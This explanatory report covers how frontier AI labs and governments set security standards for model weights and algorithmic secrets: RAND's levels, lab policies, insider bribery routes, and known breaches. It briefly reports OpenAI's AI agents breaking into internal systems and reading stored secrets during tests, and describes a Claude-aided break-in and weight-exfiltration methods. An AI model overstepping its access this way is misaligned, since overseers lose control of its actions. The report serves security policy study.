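# How frontier AI labs and governments coordinate on security standards, and why labs resist mandated levels

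## What needs protecting, and what does a security level mean?

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models matching or exceeding the most capable ones available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their models write software, work on scientific problems and find flaws in computer systems, which makes them valuable to businesses and foreign intelligence services. An intelligence service that wanted such a model could try to steal one instead of spending years and a great deal of money trying to build its own.

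Governments and labs agree that somebody ought to prevent the theft, but they agree less on who should decide how much protection is enough. Labs have so far mostly chosen their own level of security and opposed rules that would bind them to a particular one, while some officials and outside researchers want a law, a contract or a regulator to set it. Much of the argument uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that the nonprofit research organization RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A level means little unless one knows which asset it covers and which attacker it assumes.

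### What a thief would take

Training a large AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called the weights, which takes up terabytes for a frontier model. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. A thief also needs the model's architecture, meaning the structure the numbers fit into, but an expert might be able to work that out from the weights.

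Most of a lab's safeguards don't go with stolen weights, because the lab screens requests, watches for patterns of abuse and closes accounts on its own servers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, so a stolen copy will refuse at first, but the new owner can train it further until it stops refusing. The lab can't take the copy back. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. None of this applies to a model whose maker publishes the weights, since guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another.

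Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, the techniques and design know-how that let them train a better model on the same computers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, estimates that such improvements make training roughly three times more efficient each year, so a lab can match last year's result with about a third of the computing. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while stolen training methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using those methods requires computers, data and engineers, so they are worth more to a state program than to a criminal gang, although the gang could sell them.

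Secrets are also far easier to carry than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, compares 2 terabytes of weights with about 1 kilobyte a month of the most useful new ideas. A kilobyte is about 170 words of plain text, which an employee could memorize. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in casual conversation at a party.

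An intruder may also want to tamper with a model or sabotage it. Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND study, lists both threats alongside theft in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). Theft may go unnoticed because it leaves the original in place, whereas tampering changes the model. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a backdoor (a hidden flaw it can trigger later) and saves it for a war. A saboteur tries to make the model or the machines fail, for instance by ruining a training run.

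RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, not tampering, sabotage, or the theft of algorithms and training data. So a lab that truthfully reports reaching SL3 has told the public little about its protection against sabotage. A few measures do help against both theft and sabotage. At SL3, for example, the lab keeps a read-only reference copy of its security software and frequently compares the running software with it. A mismatch could expose either kind of intruder.

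### The five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from the labs, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by their staff, time and money. They defined each security level as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. For each level, they then listed measures that would roughly get a lab there. The lists are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything on the lists for SL1 and SL2.

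| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough means | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login step besides the password; a log of who opened the weights; software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; break-in tests by an outside firm |
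| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money and skill but real access | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorized staff; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; regular staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as wiretapping | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no personal devices near the weights; chips that keep the weights encrypted during use |
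| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

The last two rows both describe states, but they differ in how much priority the state gives the target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. Only a handful of targets ever face the billion-dollar operations described in the SL5 row. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether some government would count it among those few targets. RAND did not try to settle that question. Its levels match security measures to attackers but don't specify which attackers a lab should be able to stop.

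RAND relied on expert judgment to match security measures to attackers. It asked its experts to rate how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed against an ordinary technology company using each of 38 methods of getting at the weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-in. RAND initially assigned defenses against each method to the lowest security level whose attacker had more than a one-in-five chance of succeeding with it, then adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation.

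A level thus has two meanings. It can mean a result, that attackers of a given class will probably fail, or it can mean a checklist of security measures. A lab could complete the checklist and still lose its weights to attackers because of an extra copy on a forgotten server. Nobody can observe the result directly without a real attack or a very good imitation of one, so in practice people look at the checklist. RAND warned against reading too much into its lists, calling them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A compliance regime would add bodies that set the standard, check it and punish violations. Anyone who wants to write "SL4" into a law has to decide whether the law requires the result or the checklist.

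The experts also largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. This disagreement is awkward because the upper levels matter most to a government worried about foreign intelligence services.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

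In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and that a lab would probably need the national security community's help. Commercial models have to serve customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. Engineers had yet to develop several items on the SL5 list. RAND also defined SL5 more cautiously than the four lower levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. A year later Nevo still thought the United States was years away from this kind of protection, and knew of no facility that could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it from a top-priority state operation.

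RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) narrows that verdict, concluding that an SL5 data center for inference (running a model that has already been trained) could be built today with proven technology. Its design splits the system into strictly separate parts, joins them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proof to check the most critical components. The facility would be less convenient to use because it has limited outside connections, fixed software and few people allowed near the machines. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that detailed design and prototyping should start now.

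The 2026 design is for running finished models. It does not cover the place where researchers train and modify new ones, with many people and constantly changing code, so it does not overturn the 2024 judgment for a whole lab. Another group, the SL5 Task Force, is doing research and prototyping to turn SL5, the top of the scale, into a standard that AI companies could adopt, according to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

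### One scale for weights, another for secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the most important revision of the scale in July 2026. They kept the five classes of attacker unchanged, renamed the existing levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), and added ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic secrets, which they call insights. A lab might reasonably meet WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks spies are more interested in its weights than in its insights. "SL3" with no prefix normally means the 2024 level for weights.

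The two scales differ because a lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places, while its ideas are spread across code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartments, so that no employee knows more than the job requires. At ISL2, this is little more than a habit of sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL4 adds foreign travel restrictions and rooms shielded against stray radio signals. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. They expect protecting ideas to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, and they take no position on which ideas a lab should keep secret.

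Dean had already split the scale in much the same way in 2025, but with a stricter test. Under Dean's definition, a lab meets a given weights level only if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to steal the weights within two months. RAND's definition uses the word "likely" without giving a probability or a time limit. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the facts about a lab and still rate it one level apart.

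### A bribed employee

A foreign intelligence service that pays a researcher to copy the weights doesn't have to reveal who it is. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target. The recruiter might tell a researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down, or pay one with no grievance to try out a "demo product". Loyalty is a weaker defense than it seems because a loyal employee may not realize they are helping a foreign service.

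RAND's experts gave amateurs and lone professionals at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding with bribery. Their estimates were 60 to 80 percent for crime syndicates and standard state operations, and above 80 percent for a state's top-priority operation. These estimates are for a company with SL1-type security, and a bribe counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remain.

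At SL2 the weights exist only on servers, so the researcher cannot walk out with a laptop that contains them. Reaching them requires a hardware key and a connection through the internal network, and the system records each access in a log that nobody can edit. But this researcher has the key and permission to use it, because the SL2 list gives access to the whole team developing the model. RAND says explicitly that SL2 does not account for insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The log would help the lab work out afterwards who took the weights.

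SL3 removes the opportunity by preventing anyone, however senior, from reading the weights directly. Staff work through software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave, or on a server that accepts any code but strictly limits how much data can get out. For the server, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 months, or more than eighty years, to leak through one account. But a compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises labs to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time to about eight years. RAND's example allows fifty accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could extract the smaller copy in two months.

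Labs sometimes have legitimate reasons to copy the whole file, such as opening a new data center. At SL3 no more than 20 people can do so, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, so a briber would have to corrupt a group. Anyone with access to the weights also goes through extensive screening every six months, and the lab trains colleagues to report odd behavior. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

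A patient intelligence service could get around this by bribing the engineer who maintains the software that enforces the quota, or by training a candidate of its own and getting that person hired. RAND's experts gave the second method at most a 20 percent chance when a crime syndicate tries it and 40 to 60 percent in a standard state operation. At SL4, the lab moves the limit on outgoing data into hardware, where a code change cannot lift it. It also protects its monitoring logs in hardware, delays outgoing data so that reviewers can check it first, and keeps personal devices away from the machines. It tests employees' integrity from time to time and has its own specialists try to steal the weights. These measures slow work and inconvenience staff far more than SL3 does, and the experts argued hardest over them.

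A limit on outgoing data is useless against a briber who wants an idea rather than the weights, because the researcher can remember the idea. Dean guessed in 2025 that $5,000 to an office cleaner might buy important secrets from a leading American lab. Compartmentalizing information helps by reducing what any one person can sell.

### Guarding a lab and testing a model

Officials use "AI security" to mean two different jobs. The first, which is the subject here, is preventing anyone from stealing, altering or damaging what a lab holds. The second is testing whether a model could help an attacker target someone else, for example by finding a way into a bank's network. The jobs require different skills and evidence. A tester can learn a great deal about a model's hacking ability through an ordinary customer account without learning anything about how well the lab protects its servers.

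RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on hacking exercises from an earlier study. In that study, people who had AI help did not do measurably better than people without it. Given simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

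Results like that matter for lab security because the five classes of attacker are defined by how many people, weeks and dollars they have. The definitions date from 2024, and the July 2026 revision reprinted them unchanged. Hacking exercises are easier than breaking into a real company's network, but if $20 now buys work that used to take a trained person, the amateur with $1,000, at the lowest level of the scale, is a more serious threat than the SL1 list was written for.

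Five American agencies have a part in one job or the other:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also belongs to the Commerce Department and writes technical standards, including the rules for contractors' handling of sensitive government data that RAND put on its SL3 list.
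- NSA, the National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own classified networks.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people for security clearances and inspects contractors that hold classified material.

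## What have the labs promised on security, and how secure are they?

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders (employees or contractors who might steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or under pressure), and to limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs required it. The companies did not say which attackers they expected to stop, set no deadline and appointed nobody to check whether they kept their promises. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

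At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to what they found. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published policies, eleven of which include measures to protect model weights. Under most of these policies, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger protection once a model crosses a stated threshold.

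| Lab and date of policy | Security promised | What triggers it | Who checks | When the lab may do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own ASL-3 standard or better; roughly SL4 only as a recommendation to the whole industry | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic; outside reviewers read its risk reports in some cases | It may swap measures but not weaken them overall; the SL4 recommendation binds it only in certain situations involving rivals |
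| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Roughly SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | "Critical capability levels", such as automating AI research | DeepMind | If other developers do not adopt similar protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" standard that names no attacker; a "Critical" standard to follow | A model that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm (High) or creates a new kind of threat (Critical) | An internal group advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees | If a rival has an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under three conditions |
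| Meta, 2025 | Protection against hacking and theft; no attacker named | A model that Meta rates as High or Critical risk | Meta | At the Critical rating, where protection is not technically feasible or commercially practicable |
| xAI, 2025 | Protection against theft by a motivated attacker who is not a state | None; the promise covers critical model information at all times | xAI | No stated condition |

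None of the five has an outside body certify that it has reached the level it promised. xAI doesn't promise to keep out foreign intelligence services, the attackers that governments worry about most, and it describes its framework as procedures it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, including Meta's but not xAI's. Meta's wording excuses it from protections that aren't commercially practicable, and a company can nearly always argue that an expensive one isn't.

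### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic calls its groups of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but they are different standards. As quoted by AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, the ASL-3 security standard should make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard does not cover attacks by state programs that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with state-level resources.

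On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exceptions to its security standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect when it released Claude Opus 4. The term "sophisticated insider" includes people who can request access to systems that process the weights, probably a good part of the technical staff at an AI company.

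Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog now attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One danger behind ASL-3 is that many people with modest training could use a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get around the safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that works against all of them, than through theft of the model. In its view, the few employees capable of stealing the model did not change the risk much. The other danger is that AI systems could sabotage the company's own research, which doesn't require theft.

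AI Lab Watch called the exception dubious because an outsider who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access. A lab that can't stop its insiders therefore can't stop many outsiders either. RAND's experts also gave bribery high success rates, which is another reason to doubt that the insider risk is small. The argument about numbers has a weakness too, because a single thief can give everyone the file by posting it online, much as happened with Meta's model in 2023.

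AI Lab Watch presumed that Anthropic changed the standard because it had to meet it and couldn't. The timing is consistent with that, but Anthropic's own explanation was about threats, not its readiness, and it may have reviewed the rule closely that week because the rule was about to take effect. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described more than 100 security controls. Some of them, such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems, would hinder a dishonest engineer as well as a hacker. But Anthropic stopped promising that its controls would be enough to stop insiders. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

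### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still based on a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic also planned an ASL-4 security standard that would protect model weights from state-level adversaries. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps that separation.

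Anthropic has unilaterally promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons risks. For models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, it promises ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by humans or AI systems. These commitments are useful, but the promised research doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping a foreign intelligence service.

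The recommendations to the industry go much further. A developer whose model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, and so would one whose model could automate AI research. The second developer would also need controls strong enough to restrain its most privileged engineers and its own chief executive. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one lab stopped to meet them alone, less careful labs might take the lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that the old policy had presented some of them, including protection against theft by states, as unilateral commitments.

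Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that only it has a highly capable model, and that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it at least matches them. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

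A race among several labs, some careful and some not, meets neither condition for a mandatory delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic's SL4 recommendation would base the required strength of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers and states inside the regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. If the leading AI powers all joined such a regime and kept to it, the level each lab needed could fall. No such regime exists, so for now the recommendation amounts to defending against all of those powers.

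### DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five whose plan directly uses RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and assigns a security level to each. The security levels start at controls "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". AI Lab Watch reads the framework as assigning about SL3 to models that come close to automating AI research, and about SL4 to models that work with essentially no human involvement.

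Outsiders can at least dispute these numbers. For example, someone who thinks a model that can run a lab's research by itself would attract a billion-dollar theft attempt could argue that the model needs SL5, not SL4. OpenAI's and Meta's policies contain nothing this specific to dispute.

But DeepMind only recommends the levels, and does so for the industry collectively. It argues that its own protections would reduce the risk to society only if other developers provided similar ones. Its adoption of the protocols therefore "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind sets no test for deciding this. It doesn't say how many rivals would have to fall short, or by how much, or whether it would announce that it had lowered its own protections. AI Lab Watch also found no details that would make the plans credible, and no way to hold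 DeepMind to them.

DeepMind promises controls and detections "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. These are items on RAND's checklists, and they don't guarantee a particular result. DeepMind could install most of the SL4 measures and claim to be "generally aligned" without knowing whether they would stop a state hacking group.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has the most carefully worded escape clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, says that a model with High capability must have "appropriate" security controls while OpenAI is developing it and must not go to customers until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A separate clause deals with another developer that builds or releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements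 in that area, provided that it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back that up.

If a rival released a model that could help beginners make a known pathogen, OpenAI could open an account and test whether the model refuses to help. If it didn't refuse, that would be strong evidence that the rival's safeguards against misuse are weak. OpenAI can't check how the rival guards its servers in this way, and would learn of weak security only if a breach became public. It also couldn't easily show that its own security is better without revealing details that help an attacker. Read literally, the clause is therefore fairly usable for misuse safeguards but hardly usable for security. A looser reading would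 let OpenAI weaken its own security because it suspected that a rival's was weak.

The reasoning behind the clause also fits security less well. Locking up a model does less to prevent harm once an equally dangerous one is freely available. But a foreign intelligence service may want OpenAI's model for abilities that the rival's model lacks, and the rival's carelessness doesn't reduce that interest.

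OpenAI's requirement may also be low to begin with. AI Lab Watch guessed that the themes of the High standard describe SL2 or slightly better. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more cautious and called it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". The cautious verdict is safer because the guess is based on reading a document, not on an inspection.

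OpenAI said in 2025 that it would define the security standard for its Critical threshold later. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was then developing. By then, it had paused its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial, error and reward) and introduced emergency safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, it remained to be seen whether the next Preparedness Framework would make those safeguards permanent. OpenAI thus seems to have reached the threshold before it had a settled rule for how to respond, though pausing the run suggests that it takes its framework seriously.

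### What intruders have reached

The public record of breaches from 2023 to 2026 is short and uneven. The two clearest losses of model weights were at Meta and Mistral, and neither required a break-in. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody posted it online. In January 2024, chief executive Arthur Mensch said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models.

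Also in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to two people familiar with the incident who spoke to *The New York Times*. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board but not the public. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprinted the Times account more than a year after the event. The stolen details fall under RAND's newer scale for algorithmic secrets, not its scale for weights.

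The best-established case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than a thousand confidential files over about a year while secretly working with companies in China, and Google discovered this only months after most of the copying had stopped. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models, but did not contain a model's weights. A jury weighed the evidence in this case, whereas most of the other incidents are known only from anonymous sources or the companies' own accounts.

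Anthropic had its own security incident in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to a small group of companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cited Bloomberg in reporting that members of a private online chat had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. The group had access to the model but not a copy of it, despite the word "leaked" in the headline, so Anthropic could still cut them off. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that they hadn't used it for cyberattacks.

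Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, it also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that supplier. This was the second lapse involving Mythos, since Fortune had first learned of the model from details that Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, argued that if a random chat group had got in, China must have too, but this is a guess. His stronger argument is that with some 40 companies in the program, thousands of people probably had access, and a leak was close to inevitable.

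### The Hacktron break-in

The most telling test of a lab's security so far was unsolicited. On July 25, 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, gained control of several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to the company's internal code. Less than 72 hours earlier, they had started looking for a way in, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) is their own account of the work. To prove their access without learning anything sensitive, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main code repository and then stopped.

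The researchers believed they could also have reached other services connected to the accounts, potentially including email and internal chat, but they didn't try. They did not claim to have reached any model weights. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Deutscher dates the episode to June, but the researchers' hour-by-hour timeline puts it in July.

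OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 bounty. According to the researchers, OpenAI later clarified that the bounty was for the flaw in its own systems. The break-in began on a discussion forum that another company hosted. OpenAI's bounty rules put that forum off limits, but a malicious hacker wouldn't have followed them.

Three people working for three days put in about nine days of labor, less than the several weeks RAND assumes for the lone professional SL2 is meant to stop. On this evidence, OpenAI's code was vulnerable in July 2026 to an attack that needed no more labor than SL2 is meant to withstand. The comparison is rough, though, because the three were specialists who had spent months studying frontier AI companies before those 72 hours. It is also weak evidence about the security of the weights, which OpenAI may guard far better than its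 code.

An attacker can also be an AI. During tests of their hacking skills that same month, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical account.

These cases are better evidence of the risks from people and suppliers than of how well labs protect the systems that store their model weights. An employee took Google's files, a customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, a contractor's worker helped outsiders get access to Mythos, and an outside company hosted the forum that led to OpenAI's code. In May 2025, Anthropic removed insiders, and others using insiders' access, from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. None of the incidents at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is known to have given an outsider a full copy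 of a frontier model. That is real evidence against the most pessimistic view of these labs' security, but it is weak evidence about foreign intelligence services, which have every reason to avoid detection.

### The critics and the labs' answers

AI Lab Watch also argued that the labs, in their 2025 policies, planned only SL3 or SL4 for very powerful AI, and that this was far too little. It considered a model that makes a lab's own researchers perhaps ten times faster. If a competitor could steal that model as soon as it existed, the lab couldn't slow down for safety without falling behind. The blog agreed that labs did not need SL5 yet, but it thought reaching SL5 would take at least a couple of years regardless of spending, so labs should start early and build the option of switching to it quickly.

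The blog's estimates of cost and time were, by its own account, impressions from conversations with security specialists. They match Nevo's estimate. RAND's 2026 data center design doesn't cover the research floor, where labs would build the systems AI Lab Watch refers to.

It also asked each company to say what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit openly when it falls short, which would take little effort. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to doing this. Its recommendations to the industry state publicly what Anthropic thinks adequate protection would be, alongside a list of what Anthropic will actually do. Anthropic must also discuss in its regular risk reports whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendation. This gives the critics the candor they asked for, but the recommendations call for SL4 rather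 than SL5, and they came with a weaker promise from Anthropic. DeepMind's framework already includes its response to the same complaint, which is that one company's protections achieve little unless the others have them.

OpenAI has responded more directly to another critic, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had warned its board in a memo that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he said the memo was part of the reason. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times*, in the story that The Star reprinted, that his concerns had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including the 2023 intrusion, which it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Her statements, even if true, do not show whether a state could break into OpenAI's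 systems.

### Why outsiders cannot measure a lab's level

That dispute is hard to settle because a security level is a claim about how well a lab would withstand attacks that haven't happened. The break-in at OpenAI could reveal a specific weakness, but no length of time without a known break-in can prove that a lab is secure. A lab that has never reported a theft may have excellent defenses, poor ones that nobody has tried to breach, or an intruder it hasn't noticed.

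A lab may also have noticed a breach and kept quiet. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from journalists. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that no rule in force required AI developers to tell the public when they lose control of a model in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore dominate the list of recent incidents because they disclose more, or attract more attention from hackers and reporters, and not because they are the least secure.

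Inspecting a lab's defenses would help outsiders judge its security more than counting incidents would, but they can see few of the details they would need. A detailed description would also help thieves, so labs publish principles instead, and the same principles could describe a strong system or a weak one. OpenAI has committed to publishing summaries of its security audits, but AI Lab Watch complained that the company had ignored similar commitments before.

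Anthropic has gone further than most labs in inviting outside review, but mainly for purposes other than testing its security. It commits to a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. The reviewers must have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, a different skill from breaking into networks. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It says this check examines "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

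Like other outsiders, rival labs have no reliable way to check a company's security. AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate its security level, so each lab has grounds to worry that the others are cutting corners. Yet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have all made part of their promises depend on how well their competitors protect themselves.

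## Why does racing to release weaken security?

A lab that tightens its security bears all the expense and delay, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to hack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality. Competition adds to the problem because a rival can release a better model while the lab is still improving its security. So a lab can end up with too little protection even if everyone who works there takes the threat seriously.

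### What a lab would choose to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, published the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security in 2002. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain the reasoning behind it. The firm has something worth stealing. If it spends nothing more on security, the probability of a breach is v, and a breach would cost it L dollars. Spending z dollars lowers the probability to S(z). The firm chooses the z that makes this expression as large as possible:

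(v − S(z))L − z

The first part is the loss the firm can expect to avoid, and z is what it spends on security. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so the first million dollars removes more risk than the tenth, and no amount removes all of it. One simple formula that fits these assumptions is S(z) = v/(az + 1), where a sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. One more dollar of security then cuts the expected loss by vaL/(az + 1)² dollars. The firm should keep spending until that reduction falls to one dollar, at z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a.

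An imaginary lab with the invented values v = 0.5, a = 0.1 per $1 million, and L = $2 billion would spend $90 million on security, cutting its risk of a breach from 50 percent to 5 percent. Stopping there makes sense for the lab, because spending another $1 million would reduce its expected loss by less than $1 million.

Suppose a theft would also cost the public $48 billion, for a total of $50 billion. Counting the public's losses, the best amount to spend on security is $490 million, which lowers the risk of theft to 1 percent. The extra $400 million would prevent $2 billion in expected losses, but only $80 million of that would have fallen on the lab. A chief executive who spent it would give up $320 million of shareholders' wealth to spare other people $1.92 billion in expected harm.

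Racing to release makes security more expensive. Suppose each dollar a lab spends on security costs it another $3 because releases slip and customers go elsewhere. A dollar of protection then costs $4, so the lab stops at $40 million and accepts a 10 percent risk. That is double the risk it would accept without the cost of delay, even though nobody at the lab has become more careless.

| What the decision counts | Best spending on security | Risk of a breach | Expected loss to the public |
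|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own loss | $90 million | 5% | $2.4 billion |
| The lab's own loss, plus $3 of delay per dollar | $40 million | 10% | $4.8 billion |
| Everyone's loss | $490 million | 1% | $480 million |
| Everyone's loss, plus $3 of delay per dollar | $240 million | 2% | $960 million |

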